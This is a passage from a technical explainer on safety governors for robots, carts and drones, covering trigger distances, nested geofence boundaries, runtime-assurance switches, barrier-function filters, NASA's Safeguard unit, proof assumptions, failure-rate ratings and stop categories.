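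Mitsch and colleagues also prove a stronger property, passive friendly safety, which assumes that the other party cooperates. The robot must stop early enough that a moving obstacle, given a reasonable time to react and brake, can avoid the collision too. The cart would then have to stop while the owner still has room to notice and halt within the limit. Suppose the cart beeps when it stops, and the owner walks on for a second before noticing and then takes 0.75 m to come to a standstill. The owner covers another 2.25 m in total, so the trigger distance at full speed falls from 2.9 m to about 0.7 m. It would make more sense to beep earlier, so that the owner and the cart slow down at the same time.

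For a keep-out limit, the engineer adds all these terms instead of subtracting them. For example, a warehouse truck with the cart's speed, brakes, delay and position error might have to stay 5 m from anyone wearing a tag. If a worker is walking towards the truck at 1.5 m/s, it has to begin reacting when they are 9.7 m apart. The worker can still walk right up to the truck once it has stopped.

### An aircraft that loses power

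A multirotor drone brakes by tilting backwards, which works only while its motors run. If the governor cuts the power, the drone keeps much of its forward speed as it falls. Ignoring drag, the fall takes √(2 × height / g) seconds, where g is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.81 m/s². From 100 m that is about 4.5 s, so for a drone flying at 15 m/s

distance = speed × √(2 × height / g) = 15 × 4.5, or about 68 m.

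FOCA's *How to apply for an Operational Authorisation* (2025), guidance from the Swiss aviation regulator, gives this formula for helicopters and multirotors, with half the aircraft's width added. It does not apply to aeroplanes, which may glide. Leaving out drag is cautious in still air, because drag shortens the distance, but wind blowing towards the boundary can carry the drone farther.

Young, Dill and colleagues had not yet solved the problem of wind when they wrote *SAFEGUARD*, a progress report on NASA's independent geofencing unit. One approach they were exploring was to check the forecast before each flight and assume the wind would be worse. They also suggested grounding the drone when the wind exceeds a set speed.

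The same drone needs far less room if its motors still work. FOCA's formula for stopping in a hover is the cart's braking formula with a deceleration that depends on how far the drone tilts. At 45 degrees the drone slows by 9.81 m/s every second and stops from 15 m/s in about 11.5 m. Falling takes six times as much room, and the governor has to reserve that distance even if it will normally brake, because the fault may be in the motors or the autopilot.

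A parachute softens the landing but may move it farther away. If one opens after 1 s and lowers the drone at 5 m/s, the descent from 100 m takes 20 s. FOCA considers it unrealistic to plan for a wind below 3 m/s. A 3 m/s wind carries the drone 60 m during the descent, which, added to the 15 m it flew before the parachute opened, makes 75 m. In an 8 m/s wind, the total is 175 m.

### Boundaries inside boundaries

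Drone engineers usually draw several boundaries, one inside another, because braking and falling need such different distances. Young and colleagues use three. The outermost, the hard boundary, is the limit itself. The terminate boundary lies inside it, at the maximum distance the drone could travel after the governor ends the flight. The warning boundary is farther in. Its distance from the hard boundary is that maximum distance multiplied by a factor greater than 1, which the operator can adjust. When the drone crosses the warning boundary, the autopilot has a chance to turn the drone back. If the drone reaches the terminate boundary, the governor treats it as out of control.

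The operator has to choose a factor that leaves the drone room to stop between warning and termination. For the drone that falls 68 m, a factor of 1.5 puts the warning boundary 102 m inside the limit and leaves 34 m between warning and termination. At 15 m/s, that is enough for one second of reaction (15 m) and a powered stop (11.5 m), with about 7 m left for position error. A factor of 1.2 would leave less than 14 m, which the drone crosses in under a second, so the governor would cut power to a working drone before it had begun to brake.

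In one of NASA's flight tests, a drone flew towards a no-fly zone at 8 m/s and turned back at the warning. It then approached twice more, more slowly each time. Because the margins shrink as the drone slows, it got closer each time before the warning. The researchers then simulated an autopilot that ignored the warning. The drone flew on to the terminate boundary, where the unit's signal stopped it from entering the zone. The researchers had the signal trigger a landing instead of cutting the motors, to avoid wrecking the aircraft. The test therefore supports the logic of the boundaries, but it does not show that the falling distance was calculated correctly.

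Afman, Franklin and colleagues (2016), in *On the Design and Optimization of an Autonomous Microgravity Enabling Aerial Robot*, describe a drone designed to fly a steep arc up to about 120 m and back down, giving the experiments on board a few seconds of near-weightlessness. Their design includes a useful general definition of the termination boundary. It is the edge of the critical volume, the largest part of the fenced space in which the drone would still stay inside the fence if its motors were cut. If the drone leaves this volume, a separate system cuts the power. The critical volume contains a smaller one, a cone around the planned path, and a drone that strays out of the cone abandons its run and returns to the start of the path. The vehicle had hovered but had not yet flown the arc, so the design was still untested in that flight.

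The critical volume generally has a different shape from the fence. Inside a circular fence, for example, it narrows with height. If a drone is flying level towards the fence at 15 m/s at a height of 5 m, the governor must cut the power by the time the drone is about 15 m from the fence. At a height of 25 m that distance is 34 m, and at 100 m it is 68 m. The top of the critical volume is also below the fence's ceiling, because a drone climbing at 20 m/s when its motors stop will coast up another 20 m before it begins to fall.

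Each speed gives a different tent, and a governor with one fixed boundary must use the smallest, which is the one for the drone's highest speed. Delay and position error shrink it further. For the cart, the equivalent is the 5.4 m circle around a seated owner, provided that cutting the power also applies the brakes.

Regulators' guidance for drone operators has the same nested layout. The flight geography is where the operator plans to fly. The contingency volume surrounds it and is where the pilot or autopilot should bring a straying drone back under control. The ground risk buffer lies beyond that and is the ground where the drone should come down if someone ends the flight. dipul's *Volume planner instructions* describe a German government tool that calculates all three. Under the Civil Aviation Authority's *Operational volume ground risk buffer and adjacent area*, applicants in Britain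 must explain how they sized each one, and their buffer must reflect how their own aircraft flies.

A worked example from FOCA gives an idea of the sizes. A multirotor 1.5 m across flies at 10 m/s and up to 80 m high over land that the operator controls. Its contingency volume is 22.1 m wide:

| Allowance | Distance |
|---|---|
| Satellite positioning error | 3 m |
| Error in holding position | 3 m |
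| Map error | 1 m |
| One second for the pilot to react | 10 m |
| Stopping in a hover | 5.1 m |

For the ground risk buffer, FOCA raises the height to 93.1 m to allow for altimeter error or upward overshoot, and the formula for a falling drone gives 44.3 m. The operator therefore has to plan every flight to stay at least 66.4 m inside the edge of the land. In a round field with a radius of 100 m, that leaves a circle with a radius of 34 m, or 11% of the area. As an alternative to these calculations, FOCA offers a rule of thumb, which is to make the contingency volume as wide as the distance the drone flies in ten seconds. At 10 m/s that is 100 m, which would leave no room to fly in this field.

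### Why slowing down often beats a better sensor

The cart loses room just as quickly, because area shrinks with the square of the radius. The next table gives the cart's trigger distance at four speeds and the share of the 7.6 m circle within that distance. The table assumes the worst case, in which the cart drives directly away from its owner.

| Cart's speed | Trigger, owner seated | Share of circle | Trigger, owner walking away at 1.5 m/s | Share of circle |
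|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m/s | 7.1 m | 86% | 6.1 m | 65% |
| 1 m/s | 6.7 m | 77% | 5.2 m | 47% |
| 1.5 m/s | 6.1 m | 64% | 4.2 m | 30% |
| 2 m/s | 5.4 m | 50% | 2.9 m | 15% |

A perfect distance sensor would add 0.3 m to every trigger in the table by removing the 0.3 m error. With a seated owner, slowing the cart from 2 m/s to 1.8 m/s adds slightly more than that and costs nothing to install. Halving the speed adds 1.3 m with a seated owner and 2.3 m with a walking one.

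Speed has this much influence because a faster cart rolls farther during the delay, and its braking distance grows with the square of its speed. It also takes longer to stop, which gives the owner more time to walk away. Stronger brakes shorten both the braking distance and the stopping time. Doubling the cart's braking would gain 0.67 m with a seated owner and 1.67 m with a walking one.

In the Swiss drone example, flying slower would also reduce the margin more than better positioning would. Corrected satellite positioning could reduce the combined margin of 66 m by at most 3 m, the amount FOCA allows for satellite error. Flying at 5 m/s instead of 10 m/s would reduce it to about 35 m.

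This advice fails when the sensor is too inaccurate. If the cart's distance reading could be wrong by 4.9 m, the typical error of a single smartphone under open sky, the trigger for a seated owner would be 0.8 m. Slowing down could recover at most the 1.93 m that the cart needs to react and stop, so the cart would still be confined to less than 3 m of a 7.6 m limit. A designer with such a sensor should replace it first.

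A cart that is always limited to 1 m/s can't keep up with an owner who walks at 1.5 m/s. The limit could instead vary with distance, because an engineer can solve the formula for the highest safe speed at each distance. With a seated owner, the cart could do 2 m/s out to 5.4 m, then about 1.6 m/s at 6 m and 0.6 m/s at 7 m, and would have to stop by 7.3 m. A safety filter could apply this limit smoothly, but it would also have to limit acceleration so that the cart can't speed up during the delay.

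Slowing down can also open routes that wide margins would close. Vagal and colleagues warn that in cities, the buffers around neighbouring restricted sites could interfere with one another and block legitimate flights. If two no-fly zones are 130 m apart and each has the margins from the Swiss example, a drone flying at 10 m/s can't pass between them because the margins overlap, but at 5 m/s it has a corridor about 60 m wide.

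## How is a governor built, and what can be proved about it?

The trigger distance determines when the governor must act. How it acts depends on which of two designs the engineer has chosen. A switch replaces the controller with a simple, verified one. A safety filter leaves the controller connected and corrects its commands only as much as needed to meet the limit.

### Switching to a verified fallback

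Lui Sha and colleagues developed the switch in the 1990s under the name Simplex, partly so that engineers could try new control software on a running machine. It is still the standard form of runtime assurance. It combines an advanced controller, which drives the robot well but which nobody has proved safe, with a safe controller that engineers have verified, which drives more slowly or only brakes. A decision module checks the robot's state at regular intervals and selects which controller's commands reach the motors. The governor consists of the decision module and the safe controller.

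The hard part is choosing when to switch. *SOTER* (Desai, Ghosh and colleagues, 2018) gives an exact rule and a programming framework that builds the decision module from it. If the module runs once every Δ seconds, it switches to the safe controller when any possible commands could take the robot out of its safe set within the next 2Δ seconds. The window is two periods long because the module won't check again for one period, and the safe controller may then need up to another before it acts.

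The rule requires a safe set that the robot never leaves once the safe controller is in charge. The full 7.6 m circle doesn't qualify, because a cart near the edge may be moving too fast to stop inside it. If the owner is sitting on a bench, the cart's safe set contains every combination of distance and speed from which it can brake in time. At 2 m/s the cart has to be within 5.97 m, because it needs 1.33 m to brake and its distance reading may be 0.3 m too short. If Δ is 0.15 s, the module checks 2Δ = 0.3 s ahead, and the cart can travel 0.6 m in that time. The module therefore switches at about 5.4 m, the same trigger distance that the braking formula gave. The rule also works for robots with no simple braking formula, as long as a computer can work out every state that the robot could reach in 2Δ seconds.

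Most earlier Simplex designs had no principled way to return control to the advanced controller. Desai and colleagues return control only when the robot is in a smaller, safer set, from which no commands could take it out of the safe set within 2Δ seconds. For a stationary cart that can accelerate at 1 m/s², the safer set could extend to about 7.2 m. A designer would probably choose a smaller one, perhaps 4 m, because an advanced controller that regains control at 7.2 m may drive outwards again, making the cart repeatedly stop and start near the edge of its circle.

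The safe controller should also eventually bring the robot into the safer set. A fallback that only brakes doesn't do this, so a cart that has stopped at 7.3 m stays there until its owner comes closer. This is inconvenient but safe, and the safety theorem doesn't depend on the robot returning to the safer set. A fallback that drove the cart back to its owner would meet the requirement, but it would add software to verify.

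According to the theorem, a robot that starts in its safe set and meets the other conditions never leaves the set. The proof depends only on the range of commands that the advanced controller can give, not on its code. For example, the proof might use the fact that the cart's motors can't exceed 2 m/s.

In one test, a drone took 10 s to fly between four points under an advanced controller that sometimes hit obstacles, 24 s under the safe controller alone, and 14 s when the decision module switched between them. The researchers then simulated 104 hours of flight, covering about 1,500 km. The advanced controllers were in charge more than 96% of the time, and the safe controllers took over 109 times to avoid a potential failure. The drone crashed 34 times. In every crash the decision module had switched, but the computer didn't run the safe controller soon enough, which violated the theorem's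 assumption. Desai and colleagues believe a real-time operating system, which guarantees when each program runs, would prevent these crashes, but they hadn't tried one.

A robot with several limits must rank them. In *SOTER on ROS* (2020), Shivakumar, Torfah and colleagues moved the framework to a widely used robot software platform and simulated two small wheeled robots making deliveries on a 5 by 5 grid. Monitors checked for collisions, waypoints outside a geofence and a low battery. If the planned route left the grid, the robot skipped to its next destination. When several monitors raised an alarm at once, the robot followed a ranking the programmers had set by hand: collision avoidance first, then the geofence, then the battery. The cart would need a similar ranking if its fallback drove it back to its owner, because a cyclist might be passing between them.

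### Filtering the commands

A safety filter usually relies on a control barrier function. This is a number, h, that is positive while the robot is within its limit, zero at the limit and negative beyond it. For the cart,

h = R² − distance²

where R is the limit, 7.6 m. When the cart is 6 m from its owner, h is 57.76 − 36 = 21.76. The filter lets h fall, but no faster than γh per second, where γ is a constant that the designer chooses:

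rate of change of h ≥ −γh.

When the cart is close to the owner, h is large and is allowed to fall quickly. As the cart nears the limit, the permitted rate of decrease shrinks towards zero. Even if h always falls at the maximum permitted rate, it decays exponentially and never reaches zero, so the cart never reaches the limit.

A filter needs this condition as a speed. Since h changes at −2 × distance × the rate at which the gap grows,

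growth of the gap ≤ γ × (R² − distance²) / (2 × distance).

With γ at 0.5 per second and a distance of 6 m, the distance may grow by at most 0.5 × 21.76 / 12, or 0.91 m/s. If the owner is walking away at 1.5 m/s, the cart must follow at 1.5 − 0.91 = 0.59 m/s or more. If the controller commands 0 m/s, the filter raises the command to 0.59 m/s, the smallest correction that meets the condition. The filter leaves a command of 1 m/s towards the owner unchanged.

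| Distance | Gap may grow by at most | Cart's minimum following speed if the owner walks away at 1.5 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| 4 m | 2.61 m/s | none |
| 5 m | 1.64 m/s | none |
| 6 m | 0.91 m/s | 0.59 m/s |
| 7 m | 0.31 m/s | 1.19 m/s |
| 7.6 m | 0 | 1.5 m/s |

Only movement along the line between cart and owner counts, so the filter doesn't stop the cart from circling its owner.

The formula assumes that the filter can change the cart's speed instantly. If a cart leaves a seated owner at 2 m/s and γ is 0.5, the filter begins to slow it when the gap reaches 4.6 m. To stay under the falling speed limit, the cart would have to decelerate at about 1.9 m/s², but its brakes can only manage 1.5 m/s². Changing γ can't reduce the required deceleration below about 1.75 m/s². The cart would still stop well inside the circle, at about 6.5 m, but it would have broken the condition the proof depends on. A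 designer could cap the cart's speed at 1.5 m/s, which its brakes can handle, or use a barrier function that includes speed as well as distance.

The owner can also make the condition impossible to meet. If the owner runs off at 3 m/s from 6 m away, the cart would have to follow at 2.09 m/s, slightly more than its top speed. No permitted command exists, so the governor needs a fallback such as braking. It therefore makes sense to put a switch behind the filter. A filter that makes the cart follow its owner can also drive it into something, which cutting the power on level ground can't do.

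### A filter on a fighter jet

Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, tested a filter called Guardrails on a modified F-16. Guardrails deals with the braking problem by simulating its fallback in advance. It calculates what would happen if the fallback began now, and uses the smallest margin along that simulated path as its barrier value, h. While h is positive, the aircraft still has a way out. The command that reaches the aircraft is a blend:

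command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × fallback's command, where λ = e^(−βh)

and β is a constant. Far from any limit, λ is close to 0 and the pilot flies normally. At the edge of the safe set, λ is 1 and the fallback has full control. Most barrier filters instead solve a small optimisation problem at every step to find the permitted command closest to the original. Blending takes less computation, which helps with an aircraft model that has eight variables, but the result isn't necessarily the smallest possible correction.

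The fallback was a level 180-degree turn in whichever direction was shorter. In September 2024, the U.S. Air Force Test Pilot School at Edwards Air Force Base ran fourteen tests over five flights, with a human pilot instructed to try to break the limits.

In the geofence test, the pilot flew straight at a line on the map. After about 25 s, Guardrails' commands began to differ sharply from the pilot's and banked the jet until it was flying parallel to the line. For about the next half minute the pilot commanded a hard roll towards the forbidden side, but λ stayed close to 1, the jet hardly rolled, and it remained in the permitted airspace. Later tests added an altitude floor and a limit on g-force, and in one of them the pilot repeatedly tried to break the limits for ten minutes. Singletary and colleagues report that the jet never crossed the geofence or the altitude limits.

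The jet exceeded the g-force limits of 0.2 and 4 g by fractions of a g. Guardrails capped the g-force it commanded and relied on a simple model in which the aircraft never overshoots the command, but the real aircraft overshot it. When the pilot kept pushing against an altitude limit, the jet bobbed up and down as control shifted between the pilot and the fallback. Guardrails also intervened quite far from the floor, which restricted the pilot more than necessary.

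The tests are good evidence that a filter can hold a fixed boundary against someone trying to cross it. They are weaker evidence that a governor can keep working when the machine around it fails, because Guardrails received its data from the aircraft's existing systems and sent its commands through them. The fence was a straight line fixed to the ground, and the model ignored wind. Singletary also runs 3Laws, a company that turns filters like this into products.

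An earlier quadrotor test is closer to the cart's situation because the drone's fallback was to brake to a standstill. The drone stopped from more than 100 km/h without crossing a virtual wall.

### Safeguard, a governor in its own box

Unlike Guardrails, NASA's Safeguard is independent. It has its own processor, power supply, satellite receiver, inertial sensors and altimeter, and it takes no input from the rest of the drone during flight. Before take-off, the operator loads one area the drone must stay in, any number of areas it must stay out of, and a few figures that describe how it moves. For places with poor satellite reception, the engineers tested a second positioning system, Locata, which uses transmitters on the ground.

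The unit has two output lines, one for the warning boundary and one for the terminate boundary. The warning line usually goes to the autopilot and the terminate line to a separate mechanism, such as a relay that cuts the motors' power or a parachute release. *SAFEGUARD: An Assured Safety Net Technology for UAS* (Dill, Young and Hayhurst, 2016) describes optical isolators on the outputs, which carry the signals as light so that nothing can travel back along them into the unit. Both lines start in the "violation" state and change to "compliant" only after the unit has enough evidence that the drone is within its limits, so a drone can't take off if its Safeguard unit hasn't started properly.

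Each time a new position arrives, the unit checks it against the boundaries in two ways. One is the line-crossing count, which also works for an irregular garden. The other adds up the angle that the line of sight from the drone turns through as it follows the boundary all the way round. The total is a full circle if the drone is inside and zero if it is outside. A mistake in one calculation is unlikely to appear in the other.

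The engineers wrote exact specifications for the main functions and used software that checks each step of a proof to prove many of the smaller functions inside them correct. Young and colleagues say this work uncovered polygon shapes that needed special handling. The engineers did not complete the proof. Dill and colleagues point out that proving the whole line-crossing method correct is very difficult because it probably requires a famously awkward theorem about closed curves.

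The proofs also assume numbers of unlimited precision, but computers round them. A common 32-bit format stores longitudes near 100 degrees in steps of about 0.0000076 degrees, or 85 cm on the ground at the equator. Rounding to the nearest step can shift a position by 42 cm, more than the cart's allowance for error. Dill and colleagues therefore compared the code with its specification at 200 points for each of 500 polygons. Wherever the two disagreed, they checked that the point was very close to an edge, where a small margin makes the disagreement harmless.

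The software was developed to NASA's standard for mission-critical software on uncrewed spacecraft. The prototype's hardware was ordinary commercial equipment, and little work had gone into making it rugged.

In one series of flights, the engineers mounted Safeguard on an eight-rotor drone but left its outputs disconnected, so the drone could cross the boundary repeatedly, at different speeds, and trigger every possible output. Young and colleagues found no false alarms and no missed detections. They also flew close to buildings to degrade the satellite signals. These results support the governor's detection function but not its power cut.

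NASA later included Safeguard in a larger system that also monitored the battery, radio link, motors and autopilot. Ancel, Moore and colleagues describe 115 flights of this system between 2021 and 2023 in *Testing a Run-Time Assurance Framework Coupled with Integrated Risk Mitigation Capabilities*. In the first 61, the system only recorded what it would have done, and in the remaining 54 it acted. When it detected several hazards at once, it chose the most urgent response. Landing immediately ranked first, followed by flying to a chosen landing point and then hovering. The drone's commercial autopilot carried out all of these manoeuvres. Ancel and colleagues acknowledge that a full design would have an independent, verified controller for when the autopilot can no longer control the aircraft.

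### What a proof covers and what it assumes

"Formally verified" can refer to very different kinds of proof. A proof about an algorithm might show that a calculation correctly identifies points inside a polygon, as in Safeguard. A proof about a model shows that a robot with certain brakes and a certain delay obeys its limit, as Mitsch and colleagues proved for collisions. Neither shows that the program on the robot's chip matches the mathematics, which requires a proof about the compiled code.

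In *A Formal Safety Net for Waypoint Following in Ground Robots*, Bohrer, Tan and colleagues (2019) connected a safety proof about a model of a robot to the code that runs on it. The robot had to follow a planned path within a set tolerance and obey speed limits at its waypoints. They first used the theorem prover KeYmaera X to prove that any command meeting certain conditions keeps the robot within these limits. Other tools then derived a monitor from the model and compiled it to machine code, producing a proof at each step. The monitor passes on the controller's command if it meets the conditions and otherwise brakes. Because the proof leaves braking, delay and tolerance as symbols, engineers can use the proof for other robots of the same type by filling in new numbers.

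The safety proof took 279 human interventions and nearly 54,000 automatic steps. Proving that the robot can also reach its waypoints took more than twice as many human interventions. This second proof is useful because a robot could pass any safety test by never moving.

The monitor also compares the robot's motion with the model. In a driving simulator, Bohrer and colleagues recorded no safety violations, but the car often moved in ways that the model didn't allow. On a course with tight turns, with the best controller, the car failed this comparison 4% of the time. On a fast course, it failed 66% of the time with every automatic controller that finished, and 48% of the time with a human driver. When the comparison fails, the strong guarantee doesn't apply, and the monitor brakes as a precaution. The proof also assumes perfect sensing.

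A cart could run a similar check whenever it stops. If wet leaves reduce its braking from 1.5 to 1 m/s², the governor can detect this from the wheels and reduce the trigger distance from 5.4 to 4.7 m. It can't detect the change before the first slippery stop, so the engineer needs to start with a cautious braking figure.

Even a complete proof of the cart's code would depend on conditions outside the code:

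| Assumption | What could make it false |
|---|---|
| The distance reading is within 0.3 m | The owner's body blocks the direct radio path |
| Braking slows the cart by 1.5 m/s every second | Wet leaves, worn brakes or a steep hill |
| The governor acts within 0.3 s | Another program occupies its processor |
| The relay cuts the power | Its contacts have welded together |
| The tag is with the owner | The tag is in the cart's basket |

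The crashes in the SOTER simulations and the F-16's g-force overshoots both came from false assumptions of this sort, and neither contradicts the mathematics. When a manufacturer describes a governor as proven safe, it helps to ask which assumptions the proof depends on and what evidence supports each one.

### Failure rates and heartbeats

A relay can fail even if every line of code is correct. Functional safety engineering deals with protection that depends on a control system working when needed. Its standards rate a safety function partly by how often it may fail dangerously. A dangerous failure of the cart's governor is one that would prevent it from stopping the cart.

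The general standard, IEC 61508, has four safety integrity levels (SIL). For a function in constant use, SIL 1 allows fewer than one dangerous failure per 100,000 hours, and each higher level is ten times stricter. ISO 13849, a standard for machinery, uses performance levels from a to e, and level d corresponds roughly to SIL 2. Aviation grades software from A to E by how severe the consequences of a failure could be.

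SIL 2 permits at most one dangerous failure per million hours of operation. If 10,000 carts each run for two hours a day, they accumulate 7.3 million hours a year, so about seven governors could fail dangerously in that time. A cart will break its limit only if its controller also makes a mistake before anyone notices that the governor has failed. This combination is much less likely if the governor tests itself at every start by opening the relay and confirming that the motors have lost power.

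The rating applies to the whole chain from distance sensor to brake, and the failure rates of the parts add up. A governor with a SIL 2 processor isn't SIL 2 if the processor reads an unrated tag and operates an unrated relay. A manufacturer can't easily establish the rating through test driving, because showing with 95% confidence that a governor fails less than once in a million hours would take about three million hours without a failure, or more than 340 years for a single cart. Engineers instead combine component failure data with design analysis and strict rules for developing the software.

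They can also duplicate parts, but the benefit depends on whether the parts fail independently. Suppose two distance sensors each fail once in 10,000 hours, and either can stop the cart. If their failures are independent, the chance of both failing in the same hour is one in 100 million. If just 2% of the failures have a common cause that disables both sensors, such as rain getting into a shared housing, the chance is about 200 times higher, or one in 500,000. Better sensors of the same kind may hardly reduce it. Safeguard has a separate power supply and a second positioning system to protect against common causes. Two governors running the same software would share every programming mistake.

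A heartbeat is a pulse that the governor sends several times a second to keep the relay closed. If a crash, a broken wire or a flat battery interrupts the pulses, the relay opens and the cart stops. With a governor that only sends a "stop" signal when the cart goes too far, the same failures would block the signal and the cart would keep moving. The pulse has to come from the code that checks the distance, because an independent timer could keep pulsing after that code has frozen. Pulses are safer than a steady voltage, which a faulty output might produce indefinitely.

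Waiting longer for a missing heartbeat reduces false stops but lets the cart travel farther before it reacts. Suppose the owner's tag sends ten heartbeats a second and 1% are lost at random. A cart that stopped for every missing heartbeat would stop by mistake about every ten seconds. If it waited for three missing heartbeats in a row, it would do so about once in 28 hours. However, it could travel 0.6 m at full speed in those 0.3 s, and the designer has to subtract that from the trigger distance. Real losses come in bursts, for instance when someone steps between the owner and the cart, so false stops would be more frequent than calculated here.

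How long to wait for a missing heartbeat depends on what the heartbeat protects. NASA's system declared the autopilot unhealthy after 10 s of silence, while Safeguard monitored the boundary separately. The cart can travel 20 m in 10 s, so a 10 s timeout would be too long for a heartbeat that enforces its limit.

### Why engineers certify the governor first

All of this work is much easier for a governor than for a capable controller. Engineers can list most of the ways a distance sensor, a threshold and a relay might fail, but nobody can fully specify how the controller should handle kerbs, dogs and shop doors in every street. A learned controller may not even contain a readable rule for staying close.

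A separate governor can also let a manufacturer update the cart's driving software, perhaps every month, without redoing the proof. This works if the proof covers every command that the motors can carry out, as in SOTER, and the new software can't alter the governor or make the cart faster.

Dill and colleagues also argue that certifying every part of a drone to the standards for crewed aircraft would cost too much, but that certifying one small unit that confines the drone might be affordable. They were still testing their assumptions about cost when they wrote.

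The advantage shrinks as the governor does more. A buried wire and a relay are easy to certify. A governor for a moving owner also needs a radio tag and an assumption about how fast people walk. If it filters commands gently, as Guardrails does, it needs a model of the robot's motion. If it has to recognise the owner by camera, the governor may need a neural network too. A designer who wants a strong guarantee may therefore have to accept a governor that stops the cart earlier and more abruptly than a more complex one would.

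## What should happen when the limit is reached?

The right fallback depends on the machine, where it is and which of its parts still work. An abrupt stop does little harm to a shopping cart, but a governor that cut a drone's power would make it fall.

### From a warning to a power cut

A governor can choose from six main fallbacks. The table lists them from the mildest to the most severe.

| Fallback | What the cart does | What must still work |
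|---|---|---|
| Warn | Beeps and buzzes the owner's tag | The beeper, and a person who reacts |
| Slow down | Drives no faster than is safe at its distance | Distance sensor and motor electronics |
| Hold | Stops with its motors on and waits for the owner | Distance sensor and motor electronics |
| Return | Gives up its task and drives back to the owner | Steering, navigation and obstacle detection |
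| Controlled stop | Brakes smoothly, then loses power | Motor electronics, for about 1.3 s |
| Immediate loss of power | Loses power at once, and its brakes clamp on | The relay and the brakes |

Return is more severe than a hold because the robot abandons its task, and it depends on more equipment than any other fallback. A drone that navigates by satellite can't fly home after losing its satellite position. The case study in *DesCert* (Shankar, Bhatt and colleagues, 2022) is a drone's fail-safe module that handles a low battery, a lost satellite position, a lost radio link and a crossed boundary, in order of priority. For example, a drone that crosses its boundary with a nearly flat battery may have to land where it is.

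The governor also has to check that a mild fallback is working while there is still time for a severe one. Suppose it orders a controlled stop, monitors the wheels for 0.3 s and opens the relay if the cart isn't slowing. At full speed the cart covers another 0.6 m in that time, so the trigger distance for a seated owner falls from 5.4 m to 4.8 m. Cutting the power immediately would save the 0.6 m but make every stop harsh.

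### The standard stop categories

Machine builders have standard names for three kinds of stop, which come from the international standard IEC 60204-1. Universal Robots' *Stop Categories*, from a maker of robot arms, lists them:

- Category 0: remove the power immediately.
- Category 1: bring the machine to a controlled stop, then remove the power.
- Category 2: bring the machine to a controlled stop and leave the power on.

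A category 0 stop is uncontrolled. Universal Robots' *Glossary* explains that the arm can leave its planned path because each joint brakes as fast as it can. The company uses this stop when the arm exceeds a safety limit or when part of the safety system has a fault.

Cutting the power to a cart does not guarantee that it will stop. Without brakes, a cart on a 5% slope would roll away and could reach about 3 m/s after 10 m, faster than its motors can drive it. Spring-applied brakes prevent this. A spring presses the brake on and an electromagnet holds it off while the power is on, so the cart stops if the power is cut, the battery goes flat or a wire breaks.

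A category 1 stop is gentler and less likely to tip the shopping out, but it relies on the motor electronics to slow the cart. The governor should therefore open the relay after a fixed time, whether or not the cart has stopped.

Category 2 suits short interruptions. OSHA, the U.S. workplace safety agency, describes its use in factories where people and robots share a space. The robot stands still with its motors powered while a person is nearby, which lets it resume sooner and reduces wear on the switches. The safety system monitors the robot while it is still and triggers an immediate stop if it moves. The cart could wait this way while its owner looks in a shop window.

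### Cutting a drone's power

NASA engineers deliberately cut the power to two drones in flight to test Safeguard, their independent geofencing unit, and to measure how the drones fell. *Safeguard with Autonomous Navigation Demonstration Technical Closeout Report* (Geuther, Glaab and colleagues, 2020) describes 48 flights totalling about four hours. The flights prepared for a competition in which companies' drones would search a 50 m square. At the first proposed site, the boundary that Safeguard had to enforce came within about 27 m of the square.

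The engineers connected Safeguard to a small explosive cutter on the motors' power cable. They had considered relays, but relays able to carry the motors' current would have been heavy and might have overheated. They rehearsed with eight flights that triggered the termination signal. In six, the signal only switched on a light, and in the other two, the cutter severed a wire that wasn't connected to the motors.

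On the flight that led to the first real power cut, the drone was supposed to complete a search and then fly towards the boundary. Instead it surged upwards when the operator switched it to automatic flight, began an emergency descent and drifted downwind towards the boundary. The safety pilot was trying to regain control when Safeguard cut the power at a height of about 39 m. The drone landed about 18 m farther on, still inside the boundary.

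The second drone flew as planned. It was 28.5 m up and moving at 4.9 m/s when it lost power, and it travelled about 15 m horizontally during a 3 s fall into a net the team had laid out. Both drones reached a falling speed of 16 or 17 m/s, about 60 km/h. A drone falling at that speed could kill someone, so cutting its power is safe only if nobody is underneath.

Both drones also travelled farther than the simple formula for a falling object predicts, the first by about 6 m and the second by about 3 m. That formula ignores the air, and both drones had the wind behind them. Safeguard's setting for extra landing distance was zero on both flights. Geuther and colleagues estimated that each knot of wind adds about 0.57 m to a fall from 30 m. The competition would allow winds of up to 15 knots, which would add 8.6 m, so they raised the setting to 10 m. A simulation with varied wind and drag supported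 that figure.

Two falls in winds of 6 and 8 knots are weak evidence for what happens at 15 knots. Geuther and colleagues recommended more flights with the new setting, and they wrote before the competition took place.

Rockets use the same fallback on a larger scale. An automatic flight termination system tracks the rocket, and if the rocket breaks the flight rules, explosive charges rupture its fuel tanks over an area that the authorities have cleared. On the first full test flight of SpaceX's Starship, on 20 April 2023, the rocket lost control and began to tumble, and the termination system fired. SpaceX later reported an unexpected delay before the rocket broke up, which its chief executive, Elon Musk, put at about 40 s. The company improved the system and tested it again before the next flight.

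In that case the governor detected the problem and gave the command, but the fallback was too weak to take effect promptly. A rehearsal that only switches on a light can't reveal this kind of fault, so engineers also have to test the fallback on a realistic machine.

### Robots that fall over or hold someone up

A two-legged robot stays upright by constantly adjusting its joints, so it falls if it loses power. If a robot 1.7 m tall toppled without bending, its head would hit the ground up to 1.7 m from its feet, at about 7 m/s. It could injure anyone standing next to it. It could also land outside its limit, so the designer has to shorten the trigger distance by up to 1.7 m.

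A category 1 stop is better for a robot that has to balance, because the robot can kneel or sit before the power goes off. However, kneeling or sitting requires the balancing software, which is usually part of the controller, so the governor depends on the system it is supposed to override. If the balancing software has failed, the robot will fall whichever stop the governor triggers.

Robots that hold something up have a similar problem. OSHA warns that a hydraulic arm can drop onto a worker if a leak reduces the pressure. A robot lifting a patient out of bed could drop the patient if its power failed, unless brakes or a self-locking mechanism held the load. Even then, the patient would be hanging in the air, so someone would need a way to lower the arm by hand.

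Gill-Lakhowal (2026), in *Physical AI Safety*, points out that stopping a robot partway through an action can create new risks. He recommends withdrawing the robot's permission to act at random moments and comparing its response with an approved plan. For the cart, these tests should include moments when it is tilted on a kerb, in a shop doorway or halfway across a road.

The safety standards for balancing robots are still incomplete. IEEE (2025), the engineers' association, found that most robot standards assume a machine that is fixed in place or stable when it stands still. BSI, Britain's standards body, reports that the main standard for driverless trucks excludes balancing robots, the one for industrial robots doesn't cover the risks of moving around, and the one for service robots doesn't cover industrial sites.

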